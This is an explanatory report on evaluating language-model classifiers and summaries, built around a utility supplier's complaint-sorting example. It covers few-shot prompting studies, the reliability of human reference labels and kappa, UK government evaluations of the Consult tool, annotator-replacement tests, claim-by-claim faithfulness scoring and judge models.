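Mistakes in examples may not be harmless today. Min and colleagues used models without instruction training and very bare prompts, so the examples had to supply the labels and format, which a modern prompt states outright. When the prompt already gives these, an example adds little besides the pairing of text and label. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) also cites later work in which larger models followed examples that contradicted what they had learned in training, while smaller models could not. A capable model may therefore copy a labelling mistake that GPT-J would have ignored.

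### How many examples help

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, March 2026) compared prompts with no examples and prompts with four, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models answered directly, first without examples and then with them.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| News stories, four topics | 87.8 → 88.6 | 78.5 → 86.0 |
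| Questions, six types | 93.0 → 93.6 | 80.2 → 77.2 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 94.5 → 96.0 | 92.1 → 93.8 |
| Tweets, ironic or not | 85.4 → 86.7 | 49.1 → 61.7 |
| Tweets, sarcastic or not | 82.8 → 83.9 | 32.1 → 43.9 |

Adding few-shot examples raised GPT-5.2's scores by 0.6 to 1.5 points. On the 500 questions, it gave three more correct answers, which could easily be luck. Qwen3-8B gained far more on three of the tasks, but it was still unusable on sarcasm, where it was right less often than a coin toss would be.

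Qwen3-8B did worse with examples only on the questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model fitted its answers too closely to the examples. The four examples left at least two of the six question types without one, and a bias towards the labels shown would produce this kind of loss. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, adding examples raised its score by 8 points, so the examples did not always do harm.

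In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (July 2026), Dwivedi and Soni gave five models zero, one, two, three, five or eight examples and scored each version on the same 200 news stories. Gemini Flash Lite's F1 score rose from 0.886 with no examples to 0.922 with two, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.845 to 0.897 with eight. Gemini's gain amounts to about seven of the 200 stories. If examples made no difference, a gap at least as large as Gemini's would still appear about 23% of the time, and one at least as large as GPT-4o-mini's about 12% of the time. Both comparisons also use whichever of the five non-zero numbers of examples scored best, which favours lucky results.

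Dwivedi and Soni estimate that reliably detecting a gain of 0.04 would take about 700 stories. Their test could therefore detect large effects but not settle whether examples help a model that already does well. For the same reason, it gives little support for choosing two examples over three.

The paper did find large effects in the Llama models. A single example raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.525 to 0.865, but with eight examples the score fell back to 0.553. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 0.907 with no examples to 0.635 with two. These drops need checking because the paper's account of how it scored the replies is inconsistent. It says an early scoring program missed the label in a long reply, but the program as printed would have found that label, and the 20-token limit would have cut the reply off before the label appeared. Also, with only two examples, at least two of the four topics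 had no example.

Tang and colleagues tested prompts with up to 160 examples. Seven models sorted software requirements into functional ones, which specify what a program must do, and non-functional ones, such as requirements for speed or security. For each requirement, the researchers automatically selected the examples with the most similar wording. On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o and three other models performed best with roughly 5 to 20 examples and gradually got worse with more. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral-7B kept improving, and the smallest model got worse from the start.

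Too many examples can therefore lower accuracy, but there is no general limit. In the experiment, the program picked the most similar examples first, so longer lists included less relevant ones. The decline may be partly due to this lower relevance rather than the number of examples.

The best number of examples also depended on the labels. When Tang and colleagues relabelled one dataset to follow the current version of an international standard, the models performed best with fewer examples than before. The researchers suggest that the new labels were closer to what the models had learned in training. If so, examples help most when the labels follow a convention that the model would not otherwise apply. Prompted models also tend to fall behind trained classifiers in these cases.

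### When examples and inputs differ in subject

All these studies took their examples from the same collections as their test texts. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina, 2025) examined the effect of using examples on a different subject from the test texts. The main task was recognising a text's genre, such as a review, a news report or a diary entry. Genre does not depend on subject, since a review may be about a book, a kettle or a concert.

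The researchers used a statistical model of word use to score texts on 25 topics, including sport, health and travel. For each topic, they picked two genres at random and took ten test texts, five of each genre, in which the topic was prominent. They classified those ten texts twice, once with prompt examples on the same topic and once with examples as unrelated to it as possible. Since the 250 test texts were the same both times, any difference in accuracy came from the examples.

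In the prompts, the genres appeared only as "Class 1" and "Class 2". The model had to list at least three differences between the two sets of examples and then apply them to the test texts. In one prompt, Class 1 included an enthusiastic review of a book about hiking, and Class 2 included a diary-like account of a small child with a hurt arm. One of the test texts was a review of a reggae album. The right criterion is that the writer is judging a product, but "texts about books and the outdoors" would fit the hiking example just as well and would not help the model classify the reggae review.

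The table gives the percentage of texts that each model classified correctly. The last column shows the proposed remedy.

| Model | Examples on the same topic | Examples on other topics | Other topics, with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 68.8 | 76.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 75.6 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
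| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.6 | 64.4 | 66.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 63.2 |

All six models did worse when the examples were on other topics. GPT-4o made 54 more errors in 250 texts and fell from first place to fourth.

The researchers recovered some of the lost accuracy by telling the model which features to use. Their detailed instructions listed features such as formality, structure, sentence length, purpose and the use of "I" or "you". They also told the model not to use subject matter or length, and named some of the subjects to ignore. This recovered a third of GPT-4o's loss and nearly half of Claude 3 Opus's. A shorter instruction to judge by genre and not by topic brought GPT-4o only to 70.0%. Removing the list of stylistic features from the detailed version reduced accuracy from 76.0% to 72.8%, which means that much of the benefit came from listing the features.

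On a second task, telling human writing from text generated by Claude 3 Sonnet, the detailed instructions seemed to close the gap completely for GPT-4o. Its accuracy was 82.8% with examples on the same topic and 65.2% with examples on other topics, but adding the instructions to the latter raised it to 85.2%. Roussinov and colleagues did not try the instructions with examples on the same topic. The instructions might have raised that score too, in which case part of the gap would remain.

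The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for ordinary prompts, which name their categories. The researchers left the names out to see what the models could infer from examples alone. A prompt that asked for "review" or "diary entry" would have supplied much of the missing criterion. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of their losses is weak evidence about current models. The ambiguity in the examples remains, because when all the examples of a category share a subject, they fit a rule about the subject as well as they fit the intended rule.

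The supplier would face this problem if its Safety examples all concerned gas and a customer then reported a scorched electric socket. The model might still answer Safety, particularly since the definition includes "any danger to people", but the gas examples give no evidence that it will. They change the probabilities of its answers without ruling any answer out. A high score on other gas complaints would not show how the model handles sockets either. To find out, the supplier needs to test it on labelled complaints about electrical dangers that are not in the prompt.

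## Human labels as the standard of correctness

Before the supplier can test its prompt on complaints about scorched sockets, someone has to decide which category each complaint belongs in. In most classification tasks, no measurement can determine the correct category, so people supply the reference labels. A test score is therefore the rate at which the model agrees with those people, who sometimes disagree with each other and are sometimes wrong.

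### How people make reference labels

Careful labelling begins with written guidelines. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), which covers a British tool for sorting public comments on transport policy, describes the usual procedure in social research. Researchers read a sample of the texts, often 100 to 200, note what each is about and group the notes into defined categories. They then use these definitions to label the remaining texts. To find out how much the labels depend on who assigns them, two or more annotators separately label some of the same texts. Where they differ, researchers may use the majority's label, or the annotators may discuss the case until they agree.

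A majority vote discards information. Suppose three trained members of staff label the complaint about the prepayment meter whose credit never arrived. Two choose Billing and one chooses Supply, so the reference label is Billing. A model that answers Supply scores 0, just as it would for answering Safety, even though one of the staff also chose Supply. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual annotators also depart from the majority label, so even a person would not get a perfect score. A person's score depends on the task, and without that figure it is hard to tell whether 80% is good for a model.

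The choice of annotators also affects how consistent the labels are. The Department for Transport cites a 2023 study by Gilardi and colleagues in which pairs of crowd workers gave the same label about 56% of the time and pairs of trained annotators 79%. ChatGPT, run twice with little randomness, gave the same label 97% of the time, although consistent labels are not necessarily correct.

### Agreement beyond chance

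Two annotators who label at random will still agree sometimes, and they will agree often if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if both annotators had assigned labels at random, each using every label as often as they actually did. In the supplier's test on 1,000 complaints, the model and the staff agreed on whether a complaint belonged under Safety 93% of the time. The staff labelled 5% of the complaints Safety, and the model labelled 10% Safety. By chance, both would choose Safety for 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of complaints, and both would choose something else for 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. These add up to p_e = 0.86, so κ = (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.5. The program that never answered Safety agreed with the staff 95% of the time, but its expected agreement was also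 95%, so its kappa is 0.

Kappa can be hard to interpret. The Department for Transport cites two scales, and a kappa of 0.71 is "substantial" agreement on one and "moderate" on the other. Kappa also tends to be low when one answer is much more common than the rest, and it assumes that annotators guess when unsure, which professionals seldom do. The department therefore recommends reporting raw agreement alongside it. Kappa's correction for chance agreement doesn't account for shared mistakes, so two members of staff who have learned the same wrong rule will have a high kappa.

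### How label errors reverse a ranking

Label errors do the least harm when they have nothing to do with the model's errors. Suppose a task has two labels, and a reference label is wrong with probability e, whatever the text. A prompt whose true accuracy is a then has an expected score of:

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

With e = 0.3, prompts that are truly right 90% and 80% of the time would score 66% and 62% on average. The better prompt still scores higher on average, but its lead shrinks from ten points to four, so chance is more likely to reverse the order.

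If the annotator makes the same errors as the model does under one of the prompts, the labels can rank the worse prompt higher even when chance plays no part. Suppose 10 of 100 complaints come from customers whose prepayment meters have cut them off. The supplier's rule puts these under Supply, but the annotator labels everything about meters as Billing. With prompt A, the model makes the same mistake and gets 80 of the other 90 complaints right. With prompt B, it gets the 10 meter complaints and 78 of the others right. By the supplier's rule, B is right on 88 complaints and A on 80. Against the faulty labels, A scores 90 and B scores 78.

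Mauck and Mueller (2023), in *Beware of Unreliable Data in Model Evaluation*, found such reversals with Flan-T5, an older Google model. They had it classify 700 short texts as polite or impolite, then scored it against two sets of labels. One set had a single person's label for each text, and the other had a label on which many annotators agreed. The two sets differed on about 30% of the texts. One prompt did better on the single labels, but another was 4.5 points better on the consensus labels, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). They found a similar reversal for three other styles of prompt. Mauck and Mueller wrote for Cleanlab, which then sold software for finding label errors. They do not explain how they chose the pairs of prompts, so their result is good evidence that reversals happen, but not of how often.

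If the only goal is to choose between two prompts, several people can recheck just the labels for cases where the prompts give different answers. Where both prompts give the same answer, the reference label affects both scores equally.

### Consult and the Scottish consultation

British ministries run about 600 public consultations a year, in which anyone can comment on a proposed policy. Some receive more than 100,000 responses. Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI, drafts a list of themes for each question, then uses a language model to assign each response to one or more themes. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Four policy staff revised and approved the themes. Six reviewers then divided the responses among themselves and corrected Consult's assignments,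 so each response had one reviewer.

Because a response can have several themes, the team calculated an F1 score for each response and averaged the scores. If Consult assigned themes A and B and the reviewer chose A, B and C, precision was 1, recall was 2/3 and F1 was 0.8. The average F1 was 0.76, and reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses. In an earlier evaluation, the F1 between two reviewers was 0.81, and they chose identical themes 62% of the time. Makinson and colleagues conclude that Consult differed from a reviewer about as much as reviewers differ from each other, though the two F1 scores come from different consultations. They also note that a reviewer's label is not inherently "correct".

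The average hides large differences on some labels. Reviewers used "Other", the label for reasons not on the list of themes, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. Consult chose "No Reason Given" 1,086 times, while reviewers chose it 723 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had apparently treated an unlisted reason as no reason. Consult's errors don't account for the whole gap, because reviewers admitted that they sometimes chose "Other" when they had overlooked a suitable theme or wanted somewhere to put negative comments.

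Makinson and colleagues argue that policy staff care more about the order of the themes than about exact counts, and that the order hardly changed. On average, a theme moved by about one place or less. But on the question they chose as an illustration, the most common theme changed from A to B. Consult counted 318 responses for A and 277 for B, whereas the reviewers' corrections gave 250 and 329. On two other questions, one theme moved five places.

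The reviewers also saw Consult's answers before giving their own. The screen showed each response beside a list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked, and the reviewer changed the ticks or saved them as they were. The median time per response was 23 seconds. A reviewer who is unsure, tired or in a hurry will probably keep the answer already given, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Each unchanged response counts as perfect agreement.

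The Department for Transport measured its tool's F1 at 0.75, kappa at 0.71 and raw agreement at 93% against labels from people who had not seen the tool's answers. When reviewers started from the tool's labels, the figures were 0.93, 0.91 and 98%. Anchoring may explain part of this rise, but the two tests used different consultations and different labellers, so the size of the effect is unknown. To measure it, the department would have to split one set of responses at random between reviewers who see the tool's labels and reviewers who do not.

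### The water commission and two groups of reviewers

With one reviewer per response, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement is ordinary variation between people. Consult's next evaluation had two groups of reviewers and used responses to the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales and received about 50,000 submissions. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult had an F1 of 0.79 with one group and 0.82 with the other, while the groups had an F1 of 0.74 with each other. These figures come from a sample of the responses (Independent Water Commission, 2025) and do not cover the long submissions from water companies and regulators, which policy experts read individually.

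The same announcement reports that Consult agreed with at least one of the groups almost 83% of the time, whereas the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, because Consult could match either group on each response, while each group could match only the other.

Simple arithmetic shows what the 83% implies about a single group. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of responses on which Consult matched each group, and b the share on which it matched both. Then:

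p₁ + p₂ − b = 83%

If agreement means choosing identical themes, Consult could match both groups only where they matched each other, so b is at most 55%. It could match exactly one group only where they differed, on 45% of responses, so b is at least 83% − 45%, or 38%. The average of p₁ and p₂ is (83% + b) / 2, which is therefore between 60.5% and 69%. On this reading, Consult matched a group more often on average than the groups matched each other, but its lead was between 5.5 and 14 points, well below the 28-point gap between 83% and 55%.

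A fairer comparison would have given a third group of people the same two chances to find a match. If that group matched each of the others 55% of the time, then by the same arithmetic it would match at least one of them on 55% to 77.5% of responses. Much of Consult's apparent lead could therefore come from the second chance. The F1 scores are better evidence because each compares one set of labels with only one other. They support the claim that Consult was at least as close to each group as the groups were to each other. Neither the announcement nor the commission's account of its methods mentions whether the reviewers saw Consult's labels first.

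Starting from Consult's labels affects measured agreement even when there are two reviewers. Suppose each reviewer independently changes 20% of the labels, and they choose different replacements whenever they change the same one. Each reviewer then agrees with Consult on 80% of responses, but the two agree with each other on only about 64%. Consult looks closer to people than people are to each other only because both reviewers edited its labels.

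The third evaluation, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), used this design on a consultation about disability benefits. In the first phase, pairs of reviewers separately checked and corrected Consult's labels for 17,000 responses. The two reviewers chose identical themes 65% of the time, and the F1 between them was 0.710. After policy experts gave more feedback on the themes, single reviewers checked the labels for another 70,738 responses and left 73% unchanged, giving Consult an F1 of 0.816. The Incubator for AI takes this as a sign that Consult does at least as well as a human process. That conclusion is weakened because the reviewers all started from Consult's labels and the two F1 scores come from different phases, with the experts' feedback in between.

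The same evaluation also has evidence that the reviewers did not simply accept Consult's labels. On responses that came through a campaign website, Consult's F1 with the two reviewers was about 0.46 and 0.42 in the first phase, and the reviewers' F1 with each other was about 0.48. In the second phase, Consult's F1 rose to about 0.86. The evaluators do not explain the increase. The themes may have been clearer, or the reviewers may have been more willing to accept Consult's labels, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. According to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the team was still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations as of September 2026 and planned a wider release in 2027.

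### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Comparing a model with people informally, as these evaluations do, leaves open how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that gives a yes or no answer. It requires at least three people to label a random sample of 50 to 100 items, which the model labels as well. The test then has five steps:

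1. Set one person aside, here called Anna.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who agree with the model and the share who agree with Anna.
3. Calculate how often the model's share is at least as high as Anna's (ρ_f), and how often Anna's is at least as high as the model's (ρ_h). Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the extra cost of a human annotator.
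5. Repeat with each of the other people set aside in turn, and correct for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose Anna and two colleagues label 100 complaints. The model and Anna do equally well on 80, the model does better on 12 and Anna does better on 8. The model therefore does at least as well as Anna on 92 complaints (ρ_f = 0.92), and Anna does at least as well as the model on 88 (ρ_h = 0.88). With no allowance, the model's lead of four complaints could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). With an allowance of 0.1, the model clearly passes the comparison with Anna (p = 0.001). A model can therefore pass the test without being better than the annotators, as long as it is not worse than most of them by more than the allowance.

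Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. At least one combination of model and technique passed on nine of the datasets. This count is generous, because each dataset had up to 24 combinations that could pass.

The test requires the same people to label every item. This requirement is often hard to meet because crowd workers often stop after a few items, and many published datasets do not identify who gave which label. Omar and colleagues, including all three researchers who proposed the original test, found that 11 of their 20 datasets could not meet it. Their AltRA-Test requires several human labels per item but no record of who gave them.

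It works by putting the model on a panel. A program draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It then makes a copy of this panel in which the model's label replaces one of the three, chosen at random. For both panels it calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two annotators. If R_h is the agreement of the human panel and R_m that of the mixed panel, the program computes:

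R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h)

The last term is the permitted loss, set by default at a tenth of the human panel's disagreement. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, and the mixed panel's alpha may fall by up to 0.04, to 0.56. The program repeats the calculation many times with new samples, and the model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

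Omar and colleagues tested 18 models. With the standard prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset. When each model used its best of five prompting techniques, the number rose to 95. Success depended mainly on the task, so passing one task is poor evidence that a model will pass another. About 100 items were often enough to reach a decision. In simulations, where the researchers knew whether the model or the people made more errors, the new test gave the correct result more often than the old one.

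Omar and colleagues state that a pass shows only that the model preserves the signal the annotators share. They recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, since otherwise there is little signal to preserve. A mistake that all the annotators make is part of that signal, so the test cannot detect it in the model. If the supplier's staff all wrongly file disconnected prepayment meters under Billing, a model that copies them raises the panel's agreement, while one that correctly follows the written rule lowers it and could fail the test. The original test has the same weakness. A model can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of annotators, such as those who speak the dialect of the texts. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group in such cases.

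### Checking labels when no reference is reliable

Some researchers doubt that people's labels should be the standard. Hansen (2026), in the Federal Reserve working paper *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, lists familiar weaknesses of human annotators, including fatigue, inattention and judgements that drift as the work goes on. Averaging several people's labels removes such errors only if they are equally likely in either direction. Hansen also cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use language models for their tasks, so a supposedly human standard may partly be another model's output.

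Hansen proposes checking a label by running the process backwards. The model first labels a text, then writes many new texts from the label. If the label captures what the original was about, the new texts should resemble it. A program measures the resemblance by turning each text into a list of numbers and calculating how closely the lists point in the same direction, which is called cosine similarity. The average similarity between the original text y and N generated texts is:

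τ = (1/N) Σ similarity(y, generated text i)

The program repeats the calculation many times, replacing the original text with one generated from the same label, to estimate what values of τ to expect when the label is right. If the original text's τ falls among the lowest 5% of those values, the researcher rejects the label.

Two conditions must hold first. When the model writes a text for a given label and then classifies that text, it must return the same label. Otherwise, a correct label could look wrong because the text was poorly written. Texts written for different labels must also be clearly distinct. If the model wrote similar texts for "positive" and "negative", a wrong label could pass as correct. Hansen found that larger and newer models met these conditions more often.

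Hansen identifies one pattern of error that the checks would still not detect. A model might consistently swap "positive" and "negative", both when classifying texts and when writing them. The two errors would cancel, and the model would pass every check. Hansen considers this very unlikely, which is reasonable for sentiment, since "positive" and "negative" have settled meanings.

It is less reasonable for categories that a user has defined in an unusual way. Suppose the model labels complaints about the late delivery of a new meter as Supply, but the supplier files them under Other. When asked to write Supply complaints, the model will include some about late meters, and it will label those Supply too when it reads them back. All the checks may then succeed, because the same error affects both the labelling and the writing. Hansen's method can expose labels that do not fit the text under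 the model's own interpretation of the categories. Someone who knows the supplier's rules still has to label some complaints to check whether that interpretation matches the supplier's.

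## Judging summaries and the errors found in them

Once the supplier has decided how to label complaints about late meters, a program can compare the model's answers with those labels. Summaries can't be checked this way because they have no single right answer. Ten careful people summarising the same report will write ten different texts, and several may be equally good. They will choose different facts as well as different words, because which facts belong in a summary depends on who will read it. For example, a safety engineer and a billing manager need different facts from a report about a gas meter.

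To score a summary, an evaluator has to compare it with the source to check whether its statements are faithful, and with the reader's needs to check whether it contains the right information. Two competent people may well disagree on the second point.

### Four kinds of error in one summary

Suppose an engineer at the supplier files this report:

> From January to March we tried a new prepayment meter in 40 flats in Leeds. Two of the meters overheated. We removed them the same day and nobody was hurt, but we do not yet know the cause. Complaints about lost credit fell from 12 in the previous quarter to 5, though we had no similar flats with the old meter for comparison. Most tenants liked the display.

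A model summarises it for the managers:

> Most tenants liked the display of the new prepayment meter, which the supplier tried in 40 flats in Leeds for six months. The new meter reduces complaints about lost credit.

The "six months" in the summary is unsupported, since January to March is three months. Researchers often call unsupported statements hallucinations, whether the source contradicts them or just doesn't contain them. The summary also omits the two meters that overheated. This doesn't make any sentence in it false, so a person who checks only what the summary contains won't find the omission.

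The clause about the display is true, but the engineer mentioned the display last, in five words, and the summary opens with it. Changing the emphasis like this can make a worrying report sound cheerful without saying anything false. The final sentence overstates a conclusion. The engineer reported one fall in complaints, in 40 flats, and warned that there was nothing to compare it with. The summary presents this as a general effect of the meter, although complaints may have fallen for another reason, such as a repair to the payment system.

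These errors overlap. Leaving out the engineer's warning is an omission, and it is also what makes the conclusion sound firmer than it is.

### Scoring the summary claim by claim

A careful checker splits the summary into claims and looks for each one in the source.

| Claim in the summary | What the report contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Most tenants liked the display | The same statement | Yes |
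| The supplier tried a new prepayment meter | The same statement | Yes |
| The trial covered 40 flats in Leeds | The same statement | Yes |
| The trial lasted six months | January to March | No |
| The new meter reduces complaints about lost credit | One fall, from 12 to 5, with no comparison | No, overstated |

Write s_i = 1 if claim i is supported and 0 if it is not. Two common ways to combine the n verdicts are:

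average score = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

strict score = the smallest of s_1, s_2, …, s_n

The summary has an average score of 3/5, or 60%. Its strict score is 0, because one unsupported claim makes the whole summary unfaithful. The average, unlike the strict score, depends on how the checker splits the text. If "40 flats" and "in Leeds" count as separate claims, the average becomes 4/6, or 67%. If the checker scores whole sentences, it becomes 0, since each of the two sentences contains an error.

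To find omissions, the checker has to work in the other direction and list what the source contains that the summary lacks:

- Two meters overheated.
- The supplier removed them the same day, and nobody was hurt.
- The cause is still unknown.
- Complaints fell from 12 to 5.
- There were no similar flats for comparison.

Most summaries should leave something out, so the length of this list of omissions does not measure quality. Someone has to decide which points the reader needs. If the managers need to know about the overheating and its unknown cause, the summary misses both essential points.

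The share of a summary's claims that the source supports is similar to precision, and the share of essential points that the summary covers is similar to recall. As in classification, a system can improve one while worsening the other. For example, a summary that says only "The supplier tried a new meter in Leeds" is completely faithful but almost useless. Readers therefore can't tell from a faithfulness score alone whether the model left out the most important fact.

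### Counting shared words

For a long time, researchers mostly avoided this work by comparing the machine's summary with one written by a person. A program counted the words, or short sequences of words, that the two shared. The best-known such measure, ROUGE, dates from 2004.

Suppose a person summarised the engineer's report as "Two new meters overheated in a trial in Leeds." A model's summary that reads "No new meters overheated in a trial in Leeds" shares eight of the nine words and has an F1 of 0.89, though it contradicts the main fact. One that reads "A pair of devices got too hot during tests in Leeds" is correct but shares only "a", "in" and "Leeds". Its recall is 3/9 and its precision is 3/11, so its F1 is 0.30.

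*Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) cites many studies in which such counts followed human judgement less closely than other methods did. This is partly because the counts treat synonyms as different words. Some newer measures compare lists of numbers that represent the text, as Hansen's check on labels does, so that "overheated" and "got too hot" count as similar.

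Word counts can still be useful in some settings. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied the short "highlights" that a language model writes about hotels for the travel site trivago. They had no human-written summaries, so they counted how many of a highlight's words also appeared in the hotel's description. The rank correlation between this count and the share of people who found an error in the highlight was 0.63, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

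The count probably worked because errors in these highlights tend to introduce new words. For example, one highlight mentioned views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai, and a program can detect that "Hudson" is missing from the description without understanding the text. It would not detect an error that replaced "two" with "no".

More elaborate methods did not reliably do better. Schmidtová and colleagues tried two small models trained to estimate whether one text follows from another. The newer one reached a correlation of 0.67 and the older one 0.08. One of the methods that compare texts as lists of numbers reached only 0.12, because a highlight about a hotel always resembles a description of that hotel, even when it contains a false detail. A scoring method needs to be tested on the kind of text it will score before anyone relies on it.

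### What people do when they rate a whole summary

Researchers usually check all these methods against human judgement, and most collections of rated summaries contain only one human verdict for each summary, either faithful or unfaithful. In principle the verdict follows the strict rule, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people go by an overall impression and accept a summary if most of it is right. A three-sentence summary with one false sentence has a strict score of 0 and an average score of 0.67, and a hurried reader may well accept it.

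The collections had no human verdicts on single sentences, so the researchers had five openly available language models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judge every sentence. They then checked whether the human verdict on the whole summary correlated better with the strict score or with the average. The first two columns of scores in the table give the largest model's results. The last two columns cover summaries that people had accepted as faithful although all five models rejected at least one sentence. A person rechecked the rejected sentences in up to 25 of these summaries per collection.

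| Collection | Correlation with strict score | Correlation with average score | Accepted summaries with a sentence that all five models rejected | Rejected sentences that a person confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

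On AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, the average score matched people's judgements better for all five models that judged the sentences. On the other two collections, this held for only three of the five.

Mistakes by the judging models could produce the same pattern, because they lower the strict score more than the average. If a model wrongly rejects 10% of good sentences, a faultless three-sentence summary has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting a strict score of 0, while its average usually stays high. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated the error rate above which such mistakes could explain the pattern. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and on the remaining two collections any rate below half was low enough to rule this explanation out. When they compared the models with a person's labels for 492 sentences, every model's error rate was within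 the limits.

The rechecked sentences are more direct evidence than the correlations. A person rechecked 78 sentences that all five models had rejected, in summaries that people had accepted, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The sample is small and includes only sentences the models rejected, so it can't be used to estimate the overall rate of such errors. But it shows that people can judge a summary faithful when it contains a plainly false sentence. The evidence for averaging is weaker on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. The researchers' simulation suggests that a gap as small as 0.03 could appear on AggreFact-CNN even if 60% of the verdicts came from averaging, but a gap that small doesn't prove that they did.

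Researchers also use different thresholds for calling a summary faithful. Malin and colleagues asked people to rate each point of a summary from 1 to 5, counted 3 or more as faithful, and averaged over the points. In the standard version of SummEval, a widely used collection of news summaries, a summary counts as faithful only if all three experts gave it a 5. A summary rated 5, 5 and 4 would fail under the SummEval rule but easily pass under the other. Readers therefore need to know which rule was used to interpret a claim that 90% of a model's summaries are faithful.

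### What happens when few raters pay attention

Checking each sentence removes the temptation to average, but it is harder work for the raters. In a second experiment with the hotel highlights, Schmidtová and colleagues paid 124 native English speakers to mark the exact words that were wrong and choose a type of error for each. They ran three pilot studies first and offered a bonus for careful work. Each person marked eight highlights and two checks containing obvious errors, such as the Hudson River view in Dubai, but only 24% of people passed the checks.

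Two annotators marked each of the 496 highlights. If passing depended on each annotator's own care, both annotators passed for only about 6% of the highlights (0.24²). According to the marks, 58% of the highlights had no errors, 20% had content that the description didn't mention, 19% had something misleading and 7% contradicted the description. But the company's own experts examined 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that annotators marked facts as errors when they couldn't quickly find them in a long description. The true share of error-free highlights is therefore probably higher than 58%, although errors that both annotators missed would lower it.

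Paid annotators can pass attention checks at a higher rate than 24%. In an older set of labels for the same kind of highlight, 30 people rated each highlight as a whole, and about two thirds of them passed the single attention check. The annotators who marked exact words in a long text had a harder task and two checks to pass.

The experts also estimated how much each of the 60 passages would matter to the business. Thirty-two contained no error. Of the rest, they expected 13 to cause hardly any complaints, 13 to cause complaints but no requests for compensation, and 2 to lead to requests for compensation or serious damage to the company's reputation. An error count doesn't distinguish between these levels of harm.

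### Judge models

A judge model is a language model that scores another model's output. For a summary, its prompt contains the source, the summary and an instruction, such as to find any information the source doesn't support. The judge may return a yes or no, a rating, or the offending words with a reason. This method doesn't require a human-written summary and costs far less than a panel of people. Schmidtová and colleagues paid almost £800 for human annotations and less than $100 for model annotations, including two or three runs to improve the prompt.

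The judges marked very different numbers of errors in the same highlights. The two groups of people marked 320 and 315, GPT-4o marked 556, and Google's Gemma 3 marked 178. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few, but those were accurate. Telling the judges to be more lenient and showing them an example of a correct highlight made them mark more errors.

Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that none of the judges agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. This is clear on the longer descriptions, where the two human groups' marks overlapped with an F1 of 0.34 and GPT-4o's best F1 with either group was 0.26. On the shorter ones, GPT-4o agreed with the groups about as well as they agreed with each other, with an F1 of 0.27 with one group and 0.29 with the other, compared with 0.28 between the groups. Unreliable human marks may partly explain a judge's low score.

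Newer judges can find errors that human annotators missed. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for unsupported content in summaries from two older collections, quote the exact words and give a reason. On QAGS-C, which has 235 summaries, both models agreed with the original label in 194 cases. Two members of the research team reconsidered the other 41 and changed 22 of the labels. Both models had contradicted the label in 21 of those 41 cases, and the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of them. For SummEval, they reconsidered the first 100 of 242 disputed cases and changed 78 labels.

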